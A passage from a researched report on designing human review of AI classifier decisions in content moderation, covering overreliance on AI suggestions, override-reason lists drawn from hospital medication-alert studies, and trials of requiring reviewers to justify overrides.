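The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a team average could hide reviewers who gain little.

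A delay of 30 seconds per case would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000 cases. Asking for the reviewer's own label first can take even longer if she has to read every case in full, although the organisation wants her to do that reading. Showing the AI's label only on request takes less time, but a reviewer who is confident and wrong may never ask for it, so she loses the AI's help when she needs it most.

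More recent experiments suggest that answering first doesn't reliably stop people from adopting the AI's mistakes. In the studies by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, many people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's still switched to wrong answers. Those studies didn't compare different orders, so people might have done even worse if they had seen the AI's answer first. The DeepMind displays without a verdict showed workers the evidence the AI had found but withheld its conclusion entirely.

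Asking for the reviewer's label first also helps after the decision, because you can tell from the log whether she missed an error or spotted it and then gave in to the AI. You can't tell this from a log of final decisions alone. Guo and colleagues' method depends on that first label too.

Hiding the label works only if the reviewer can't guess it. In the earlier example, the queue contained only posts that the classifier had labelled "threat", so every reviewer would know the AI's answer before opening the case. To hide it, the organisation would have to mix in posts with other labels. This adds work, but it also lets the organisation estimate how many threats the classifier misses.

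An organisation needn't hide the AI's label on every case. In the DeepMind data, people beat the AI on a set of low-confidence cases that made up about 15% of the total. An organisation could hide the label and ask for an independent judgment only on cases like these, which would limit the drawbacks of hiding it to those cases.

### Finding errors faster and missing them with more confidence

A better layout can save reviewers time without making their judgments more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a Microsoft screen for reviewing the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks by browsing the web. Reviewers had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, a task similar to reviewing an AI classification.

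The original screen listed every step with screenshots. In a trial with 12 people, users found the list long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

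The researchers then tried three kinds of summary, again with 12 people. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The checklist showed more directly what the agent had failed to find, but people took longest with it.

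The final design combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and reviewers could click to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each reviewed four answers on the old screen and four on the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
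| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct verdicts out of 48, which could easily be chance. The time saving is also uncertain, since the estimated range includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is large, but its range is wide and only just excludes zero. Participants could also use the web to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two screens.

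Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the new screen showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met. Reviewers saw the evidence together with the AI's verdict on it, the combination that led to overreliance in the DeepMind study. The screen could keep the links to the evidence and leave the boxes empty for the reviewer to tick. The researchers didn't test that version, and it would probably save less time.

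## How lists of override reasons are built, and what reviewers enter

When the reviewer overrides the "threat" label on the leftovers post, she may have to give a reason before she can open the next case. What the organisation learns from her entry depends on the reasons listed and on whether she picks her actual reason.

Most of the evidence about such entries comes from medication alerts in hospitals, which use rules such as "warn the doctor if she orders drug A for a patient who takes drug B" instead of AI classifiers. The warning concerns the doctor's own plan, so she can agree that the drugs interact and still go ahead. Doctors also override most of these warnings, which probably makes them less patient with the form than a moderator who overrides one label in seven. The hospital percentages are therefore poor predictions for moderation teams, but those teams could easily repeat the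 design mistakes behind them.

### The parts of the form

Choosing a reason from a fixed list takes one click, and a computer can count the results. A free-text box can capture a reason that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to read it, and people type things into it that don't belong there. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, compared the forms at ten US healthcare organisations. They left out the free text, partly because they had previously found confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in such boxes.

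The ten lists had between 3 and 100 reasons. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people who face a long list pick the top item or a random one. But a short list doesn't guarantee an answer. Two of the sites offered only three reasons and let doctors skip the question. Doctors gave a reason for 82% of overrides at one site and 8% at the other.

An organisation can find out whether the order of the reasons affects reviewers' choices by shuffling the list. If reviewers choose "joke" 40% of the time when it is at the top and 15% when it is lower down, its position accounts for most of the times they choose it at the top. Preselecting a reason is riskier than listing it first, because a reviewer can submit it without having read it.

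An "other" option lets reviewers report a reason that isn't on the list, as long as they also explain it. If the screen accepts "other" with an empty text box, choosing it becomes the fastest way to complete the form.

The designer also needs to know who will read the entry. A hospital pharmacist wants to know whether the doctor has noticed the danger and dealt with it, while the team that maintains the alerts wants to know whether the rule is faulty. An entry that helps one can be useless to the other. According to *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015), pharmacists often find doctors' reasons ambiguous. On a social platform, the reader might be a second moderator or a user who has appealed a decision about their post.

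Finally, choosing a reason can trigger an action, but at the hospitals in the comparison it nearly always just added a line to the log. A doctor could choose "defer to pharmacist" without the system necessarily notifying a pharmacist. If she chose "will monitor", she still had to order the test separately. Only one of the ten sites had reasons that triggered the precaution they described, and only for a few drug pairs.

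### Five kinds of reason on one list

People who override a label or a warning may mean quite different things:

- **The label is wrong.** The flatmates are joking.
- **The input data are wrong.** The system scored a bad translation of the post.
- **The label is right but doesn't matter here.** A woman has posted a threat she received, to ask for advice.
- **I will handle it another way.** The post is a real threat, and the reviewer wants to send it to the emergency team instead of just removing it.
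- **Someone else decided.** A supervisor has told the reviewer to leave the post up.

The organisation should respond differently to each. If the label is wrong, the model may need correcting, but if the input was a bad translation, retraining the model on the case could make it worse. The woman's post raises a question about the platform's rules, and someone needs to act today on the post for the emergency team.

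Hospital lists mix these reasons together. In a forum post, *Drug-Drug Interaction Override reasons*, Sittig, who worked on the ten-site comparison, recalls how it began. Every organisation he had worked with on an earlier study had its own list, and two colleagues were asking him for the "best set".

The ten sites showed doctors 3.1 million warnings about drug interactions in 2016. Doctors overrode 91% of them and gave a coded reason for about two million of those overrides. The researchers sorted the 177 reasons on the lists into 12 categories. Grouping those categories by what the doctor meant gives roughly this picture:

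| What the doctor meant | Examples from the lists | Share of reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| I will handle it another way | "Will monitor"; "Adjusted dose" | 45% |
| The warning is right but doesn't matter here | "Benefit outweighs risk"; "Patient tolerated before" | 24% |
| The warning is wrong, or it doesn't matter here | "Inaccurate warning"; "Insignificant" | 20% |
| Someone else decided | "Defer to primary physician"; "Per protocol" | 3% |
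| The input data are wrong | "Data error" | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant or unclear | "Patient is NOT pregnant"; "See comments" | 7% |

In at least 69% of the entries, then, the doctor did not dispute that the drugs interact, so the 91% override rate is a very poor measure of how often the warnings were wrong.

The 20% row is the hardest for people who maintain the alerts to act on, because Wright and colleagues put "inaccurate warning" and "not clinically significant" in one category. An inaccurate rule needs correcting, while an accurate rule about a trivial interaction only needs a less intrusive display.

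Each reason's share of the entries depends heavily on which reasons the sites offered. One site, which required a reason for every override, supplied two thirds of all the entries. Half the sites offered no reason in the "will monitor" category, although it was the most common category overall. Only two sites offered "data error", so its 0.1% share doesn't show how often the data were wrong.

About half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed only one. Doctors chose these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, so some of the recorded reasons are untrue. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake on a platform that used one list for threats, spam and nudity.

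### The AHRQ taxonomies

If every hospital has its own list, analysts need a way to compare the results. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, wrote one for AHRQ. It covers software that gives medical advice to doctors or directly to patients. They collected reasons from 30 articles and six organisations, and sorted them into six groups:

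- the advice doesn't apply to this patient;
- it came at a bad time or went to the wrong person;
- the user doubts the evidence for it;
- the user is worried about the effect on the patient's health;
- the patient doesn't want it;
- it is impractical, for example because of cost.

Analysts can use these groups to compare hospitals whose lists differ. But the groups describe what users reported, and Boxwala and colleagues caution that they are not meant for tracing faults in the software or its data. For example, "Clinical info/calculation incorrect" and "Does not apply to patient" are in the same subgroup, so an analyst who used the taxonomy on a classifier would have trouble separating bad inputs from bad predictions.

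The 2024 wording was also too long and abstract for a screen. The follow-up report, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), turned 28 subgroups into short entries such as "Already performed", "Not my role" and "Awaiting ____". The developer fills in the blank beforehand, for instance with "lab results", so the user only has to click.

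The follow-up recommends that each reason be specific, short, unambiguous and suited to the people who will see it. They may include patients, who increasingly have access to their own records, so the wording should be respectful. A moderation team could check the wording of its own reasons by imagining the poster reading them.

This advice is sensible, but it rests on interviews with four specialists and comments from a working group. Nobody tested whether doctors choose more accurately from the new wording. Even the experts found some reasons hard to place. The 2024 version put contraindications (medical reasons not to give a treatment) under advice that doesn't apply to the patient, while the 2025 version put them under worries about the patient's health. A hospital that switched versions would see its category totals change even if its doctors' behavior didn't.

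### What people enter when they have to

Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals, mostly from a single year. When doctors overrode a "critical" warning, they had to type a reason into a free-text box, which a pharmacist then saw. The box was blank for 53% of these overrides, possibly because the software accepted a press of the space bar or the Enter key as an answer.

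Pharmacists on the research team rated a reason as useful if it showed that the doctor knew about the interaction and had done something to limit the harm. Only 20% of responses to critical warnings were rated useful when blanks were counted as failures, and about 43% when blanks were excluded. Doctors commonly wrote that the patient was already taking both drugs. This reason often failed because the doctor hadn't added whether the patient was all right on them, so the pharmacist would still have had to call and ask.

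A stricter text box might not have helped. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add text. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Those entries account for only about 0.2% of all overrides. The menu was a much bigger problem. Doctors chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 38% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override" for another 43%. The second choice is no more informative than the first, since the log already recorded that somebody had overridden the alert. Most of the other options recorded only who had reviewed the alert or used their judgement, and none let doctors report that a rule was wrong.

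Some of the free text was more useful. One entry explained that the patient was struggling with refills due at different times and so was getting everything that day, a reason no menu option covered.

An override can be appropriate even when the reason entered for it is poor. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overridden alerts in the Saudi hospitals against patients' records and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. The sample is tiny compared with 4.2 million overrides, and it isn't representative because the researchers drew similar numbers from each type of alert. Still, it suggests that many doctors had a good reason and didn't write it down.

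Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) give more direct evidence of this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The screen required prescribers to pick one of five reasons. They chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. For 70 of the 80 unexplained cases, the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes. In 47 of the 80, the patient had already taken both drugs together, although the list included "patient has already tolerated combination". Many of these prescribers may have clicked "other" without looking for a better match.

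### Promises

The reason people give is often a promise to do something later. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that "will monitor" was one of the two most common kinds of reason. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), promises to monitor the patient or adjust the dose made up 60% of the entries.

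A more recent example is an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, which recommended a drug and some tests. It also followed fixed rules. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, report how primary-care doctors responded to it 1,243 times. The doctors overrode it 742 times and had to choose a reason each time:

| Reason chosen | Overrides |
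|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

The first four are all promises, and together make up 89% of the overrides. Samal and colleagues infer that the doctors had understood the recommendation and had sound clinical reasons to wait. That is plausible, because the alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's record, often before the doctor and patient had spoken. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". But a doctor in a hurry would probably have clicked the same options. The results don't show whether anybody measured the blood pressure again.

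Doctors could also leave the screen without giving a reason by clicking "remind me next visit". They did this 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they put the alert off again at the next visit. The researchers recognise that doctors may have used this option to avoid filling in the form.

Slight and colleagues checked prescribers' promises against patients' records. They looked only at overrides that their experts had already judged medically acceptable, and allowed between three days and 12 weeks, depending on the drug, for the prescriber to order the relevant test.

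| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | Confirmed by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

For the last row, the records had to show that the patient had been taking the newer drug for long enough, which doesn't prove the combination was harmless. The pattern still makes sense, because "already tolerated" describes something that has happened, whereas "will monitor" requires the prescriber to remember a task after the patient has left.

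The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may be less careful than their colleagues. A test ordered just after the deadline also counted as a broken promise, and one ordered elsewhere may have too. The 36% is probably lower than it would be for an average doctor, but these studies include no comparable figure for average doctors.

Overrides also look safer than they are when doctors don't do what they promised. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts could count an override as appropriate because the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. In the Harvard-linked practices, experts at first accepted 338 of the 496 overrides (68%). After reading the records, the researchers could confirm the required action or stated reason for only 214 of those 338, or 43% of all the overrides.

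Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors order the test or change the dose directly from the alert. This would remove a step, but it may not be enough. The screen in the Harvard-linked practices already let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode a warning, and they still didn't do most of the monitoring they promised. It might work better if choosing "will monitor" placed the order automatically, and a doctor who didn't want it had to cancel it. But this could also lead to unintended orders. The blood-pressure alert came with orders ticked in advance, and in four cases a doctor seems to have prescribed a drug by mistake.

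### A sample list for the threat classifier

The following list is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It has seven codes, and each one leads to a particular next step.

| Code on the screen | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not a threat: joke, quotation or figure of speech | The flatmates and the leftovers | The post stays up. A second reviewer checks a sample of these cases. |
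| Different violation | An insult with no hint of violence | The reviewer picks the new label, and the platform applies the rule for it. |
| Input missing or wrong | The system scored a bad translation | The system scores the corrected text, and the data team gets a report. |
| Threat, but allowed here | A woman shares a threat she received | The post stays up and keeps the label "threat". |
| Threat, needs urgent action | A threat against a named school | The emergency team gets the case, which stays open until someone there accepts it. |
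| Someone else must decide | A post in a dialect the reviewer doesn't know | The case moves to a named person or team, and the label stays until they decide. |
| None of these | A reason the list lacks | The reviewer writes a sentence, and a named employee reads these entries every week. |

Only the first three codes are reasons for disputing the label or the data behind it. The next three leave the AI's label in place, so choosing one shouldn't count as an override. Otherwise, the post from the woman who shared a threat would be counted as a classifier error, just as "benefit outweighs risk" inflates the override rate for medication alerts. A clearer screen would have separate controls for the label and for what happens to the post, and would show only the codes that fit the reviewer's choices.

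The list leaves out "will check later". A reviewer who wants to look at the account's history the next day can set a reminder, and the case stays open until she has looked. The list also leaves out "reviewer's decision", which would probably become the most common choice, as its equivalent did in the Saudi hospitals.

The screen shouldn't preselect any code. The text box under "None of these" should reject a blank or a single repeated letter, although no filter can stop reviewers from typing "not a threat" every time. If whoever reads the entries each week keeps seeing the same explanation, the list needs a code for it.

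Before using the list, the organisation could ask two reviewers to code the same 100 cases separately. They might well disagree about the woman's post, because she is quoting a threat and "quotation" appears in the first code. If they do, the first code should specify lyrics and film lines.

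## Trials of requiring a reason

An organisation with a good list of reason codes must still decide whether to make reviewers choose one. If it only wants data on why reviewers disagree with the AI, it can make the question optional and accept some gaps. People who favour requiring a reason usually hope it will also prevent weak overrides. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on forecasters, doctors and pilots, with very mixed results, though none of the trials below involved an AI classifier.

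### How selective a prompt has to be

The invented moderators from the first section made 110 right overrides and 40 wrong ones. Suppose the screen now requires a reason, and the moderators drop some of these overrides. Let r be the share of the right overrides that they drop and w the share of the wrong ones. Each right override they drop costs one correct decision, and each wrong one they drop gains one, so accuracy rises only if

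40 × w > 110 × r

That means w must be more than 2.75 times r. If the requirement deters 10% of right overrides, it must also deter 27.5% of wrong ones to break even.

More generally, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, w / r has to be higher than P / (1 − P), where P is override precision. The ratio has to exceed 9 for a team whose overrides are right 90% of the time, but only 1/9 for a team whose overrides are right 10% of the time, so a prompt that discourages good and bad overrides equally would help the second team. If clearing a real threat is instead three times as bad as removing a harmless post, the required ratio for the invented moderators drops from 2.75 to about 0.9.

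A trial therefore needs to measure both how many correct overrides and how many incorrect ones people drop when they have to give a reason. Most of the trials below counted only how often people went against a recommendation.

### Forecasts that people can change

Accuracy is easy to measure in forecasting because the true figure eventually becomes known. Goodwin (2000) studied people who could change a statistical forecast, which extends a regular pattern in past data, such as monthly sales. The forecast may not account for a coming event that will break the pattern, such as a promotion. A person who knows about the promotion has private evidence and should change the forecast. Earlier research had found that people also change reliable forecasts for no good reason, and ignore forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point.

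Goodwin tested three remedies:

- the statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it;
- the person had to record a reason for any change;
- the person entered an adjustment to the forecast instead of a new forecast.

The first two led people to make better use of the forecasts and made them more accurate. The third was less successful.

A required reason could plausibly be selective here, because someone who knows about a promotion can write "Promotion in May" in a second, while someone who just feels that the number looks low has little to write. But the first remedy, which required no reason, also worked. Perhaps a small extra step is enough to stop people from tinkering, and the content of the reason matters little.

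The result is encouraging for AI classifiers because it concerns accuracy and because the people had information that the statistical method lacked. But a moderator choosing between two labels can't make a small change, as a forecaster can by raising a number 3% on a whim. If the benefit came mainly from preventing small, pointless changes, requiring a reason would help less in moderation.

### Two alerts at the same hospitals

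The trial that comes closest to testing a required override reason took place at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with a common painkiller such as ibuprofen are more likely to bleed. The hospitals' ordering software already displayed a message about this, which clinicians could ignore. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to keep that message or get a new alert that they had to answer. According to the trial's registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, clinicians who got the new alert had to pause and enter a "reason for override". The researchers expected this requirement to make clinicians significantly less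 likely to order both drugs. Like the other medical alerts in this section, this one followed a fixed rule.

The new alert had no detectable benefit. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the new alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the old messages (154 of 560). The adjusted odds of going ahead with the order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). If clinicians give up 28% of orders with the old message, that interval implies they would give up roughly 15% to 35% with the new one. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

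These warnings were probably too rare to cause alert fatigue on their own. The two groups together saw 1,024 of them in 16 months, about one for every two clinicians. But the doctors saw plenty of other warnings and may have dismissed this one out of habit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

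The same team got a very different result with a stricter alert, which they also began testing in August 2006. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe that trial of nearly 2,000 clinicians in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. This time the second drug was trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people on warfarin. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except in urgent cases. To prescribe both drugs anyway, a doctor had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Doctors entered that reason only seven times. In the control group, pharmacists phoned doctors to warn them about the combination, as they had before the trial.

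After 57% of the blocks, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

These figures are a little less impressive than they look. A doctor who waited an hour and then reordered the drug counted as having complied. The 194 blocks also involved only 52 patients, so some doctors must have met the block several times for the same patient, and the share of patients who avoided the combination may not have been 57%.

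The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It later stopped the trial early because four patients in the group with the block had treatment delayed or missed. One got the antibiotic three days late, one was critically ill and never got the preventive antibiotic, and two got warfarin one and three days late. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed these harms, and that judging this would require finding out how many patients were harmed by taking both drugs.

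In the override rule, a phone call to a pharmacist adds far more to k than a text box does. The block halved the share of repeat orders, from 86.5% to 43%. As the first section showed, halving both right and wrong overrides would make the moderators in the invented example less accurate.

We can't credit the whole difference between the two trials to the phone call. The drugs, the wording and the control groups also differed.

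### Hard stops and the ways around them

The Philadelphia block was close to what hospitals call a hard stop, an alert that either prevents an action or requires a third party's approval. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. They define a soft stop as an alert that lets the user go ahead after entering a reason, so requiring a reason for an override is a soft stop.

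According to TechTarget's summary, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most of the studies reported improvements. Four compared hard stops with soft stops, and the hard stop worked better in three. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, and there the two kinds worked about equally well and better than no alert. No study compared how often the two kinds led to harm, which seems the most important comparison given what happened in Philadelphia.

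Three of the ten studies that looked at users' experience found that people disliked hard stops and worked around them. In one, staff couldn't continue past a note template until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. They recorded it no more often than before, and said they avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

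Moderators could do something similar. If replacing "threat" with "not a threat" requires a reason but replacing it with "harassment" doesn't, a reviewer in a hurry has an incentive to choose "harassment". The log would then contain fewer of the overrides the organisation was trying to reduce, but it would also contain some false labels that engineers might later use to train the model.

Users seem to accept hard stops better when the stops are uncommon. Powers and colleagues also credit organisations that involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

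### Justifying an antibiotic to colleagues

The best evidence that a request for reasons can change professional decisions comes from a trial on antibiotic prescribing. Most colds and similar infections are viral, so antibiotics don't help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 US practices, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*.

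*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the trial's protocol, describes the prompt. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a cold, flu or acute bronchitis, an alert summarised the guideline and provided an empty text box for her reason, with no ready-made answers. It warned that other clinicians could read her reason in the patient's record. If she left the box blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, nothing went into the record. The alert didn't appear for patients with certain other illnesses, because the guideline might not apply to them.

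The clinician was not strictly required to give a reason. She could go ahead without one, but her colleagues could see that she had not given it.

Practices with the prompt reduced inappropriate prescribing from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. But it also fell by about 11 points in practices without the prompt, which leaves 7.0 points as the prompt's effect. Some of the decline in both groups may have come from the study itself, because the researchers offered every clinician a short course on the guidelines, and all the clinicians knew their treatment of these infections was being studied.

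Two other treatments in the same trial help to explain the result. Some practices got an alert that listed other medicines the clinician could offer the patient. This alert also interrupted people but had no significant effect, so an interruption probably isn't enough by itself. However, the effect may not have been zero, and the trial didn't test the two alerts against each other. Clinicians in other practices got regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best 10% of their peers. Those emails significantly reduced prescribing without asking anyone for a reason.

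This suggests that concern about what colleagues think accounted for much of the effect. Persell and colleagues designed the prompt with that concern in mind, but they also expected the guideline summary to show that the profession disapproves of the prescription, and the extra step to make not prescribing the easier choice. The trial tested all of these together, so we can't tell how much writing a reason contributed.

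The protocol also included a planned year of follow-up after the prompts stopped. If the prompt taught clinicians to judge better, prescribing should stay low without it, but if it only made prescribing awkward, prescribing should rise again. A moderation team could run the same test by switching off its own prompt for a few months.

### Following a guideline and being right

Meeker and colleagues measured compliance with a guideline. A prescription counted as inappropriate if the patient had received one of the listed diagnoses and had none of the exempting conditions. It could therefore have counted as inappropriate even if the clinician had noticed something worrying in the patient's chest and was right to prescribe.

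That matters less for antibiotics than it would for a classifier. The guideline is nearly always right for a plain cold, so very few of the prescriptions that the prompt prevented can have been good. P is therefore close to zero, and a prompt can discourage people indiscriminately and still improve decisions. In the moderation example, P is 73%, so the same prompt could reduce overrides by as much and make the final labels worse.

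Doctors can also fake compliance more easily than accuracy. A doctor who wants to prescribe antibiotics without having to give a reason could enter sinusitis instead of a cold, since some patients with sinusitis do need them. Persell, Doctor and colleagues looked for such a shift in a pilot of the same prompt and found no sign of it (*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, 2016).

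The researchers also looked for people who had gone without a treatment they needed, and an organisation testing a required reason should do the same. They read the records of patients who got no antibiotic at their first visit and came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection. An antibiotic at the first visit might have helped eight of them. None of the eight died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. Eight cases are too few to show that the prompt was harmless, but without this check the researchers would have had no information on r, the share of right decisions that the prompt discouraged.

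The pilot, which involved 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, had an inconclusive main result. The odds of inappropriate prescribing were almost the same with the justification prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). Inappropriate prescribing at the clinic fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but it also fell from 12.3% to 3.4% among the four clinicians who got none of the interventions. The 28 clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions in 889 visits that year, which left little room for the prompt to reduce the number further.

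Among ten doctors at the same clinic who weren't in the study, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think the participants changed mainly because they knew somebody was watching. But the participants had volunteered, taken a course and received up to $300 a month, which could also explain the change. Either way, a company that announces a study of its moderators' overrides may see both groups become more careful and wrongly conclude that the reason box has no effect.

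### Accountability without a form

Psychologists have studied the broader question of whether people use automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Much of this work concerns automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system missed it, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. A reviewer who accepts a classifier's wrong label makes a commission error if the post shows that the label is wrong.

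Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had airline-style scenarios flown by pilots used to computerised cockpits.

Researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this made no significant difference to performance. When they looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable did better. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also links the benefit to whether people saw themselves as accountable. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance.

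The pilots' own reports are weak evidence that feeling accountable makes pilots check their instruments, because a conscientious pilot may do both. Screen designers can learn more from the failed manipulation. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so a researcher's instructions may not have added much. A moderator whose decisions have never been checked might react more strongly, but a text box won't make her feel accountable if she has learned that nobody reads it.

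These experiments also differ from an override form in that the pilots were accountable for their overall performance, including following bad advice, whereas reviewers filling in the form have to justify only their decisions to disagree.

### What might explain the mixed results

| Study | What people had to do to go ahead | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin | Record a reason for changing a forecast | Accuracy | Better |
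| Strom and colleagues | Enter a reason for the override | Orders dropped | No detectable effect |
| Strom and Schinnar | Phone the pharmacy, or enter one accepted reason | Orders dropped | Large effect, with four delayed or missed treatments |
| Meeker and colleagues | Write a reason for colleagues to see, or let the record show that there was none | Compliance with a guideline | 7.0 points better than the control trend |
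| Persell and colleagues (pilot) | The same | Compliance with a guideline | No detectable effect |

The two prompts that most clearly affected doctors both involved another person. Doctors had to speak to a pharmacist in one trial and knew that colleagues could read their reasons in the other. But knowing that someone will read the reasons may not be enough to make doctors give them. In the veterans' hospitals described in the previous section, pharmacists saw what doctors typed, yet doctors still left about half the boxes blank. The antibiotic prompt addressed this by also letting colleagues see when a doctor had left the box blank.

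Free text probably makes people think more than a menu does, because they have to come up with a reason rather than recognise one. This is a guess, since none of these trials compared the two. Behaviour can also change when people only have to click. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an alert for sinusitis at a Detroit health system. The alert appeared when a clinician chose the wrong antibiotic or too long a course, and offered the recommended prescription already filled in. To refuse, the clinician only had to click to indicate that an alternative was required. The share of patients who got the recommended treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians typically dealt with the alert in seven seconds.

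Seven seconds leaves little time for reflection, so the alert may have worked by making the recommended choice easy. Other changes between 2024 and 2025 may also have contributed, because this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment.

The Philadelphia reason box failed even though each doctor seldom saw it, so asking for reasons rarely seems sensible but does not guarantee success.

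The accuracy of the default is the factor I would expect to matter most for

If an AI classifier is nearly always right and reviewers mostly override it by mistake, almost any obstacle to overriding will improve the results. But if reviewers have good evidence that the classifier lacks, the obstacle has to deter mistaken overrides more than correct ones. Of the trials in the table, only Goodwin's measured accuracy.

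### Testing a required reason on a classifier

An organisation could test how requiring a reason affects its own reviewers' decisions by randomly assigning each reviewer to a screen that requires one or a screen that doesn't. Assigning posts at random instead would be a mistake, because a reviewer who has just had to explain one override may be more careful with the next, even when no reason is required. To avoid a similar problem, the antibiotic trial assigned whole clinics, and chose clinics in separate buildings so that clinicians in different groups wouldn't influence each other.

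Someone who doesn't know which group each post came from would then check the overrides. If there are only two labels, the accepted posts don't need to be checked for this comparison, because the AI should be about equally accurate in both groups and only overrides change the result.

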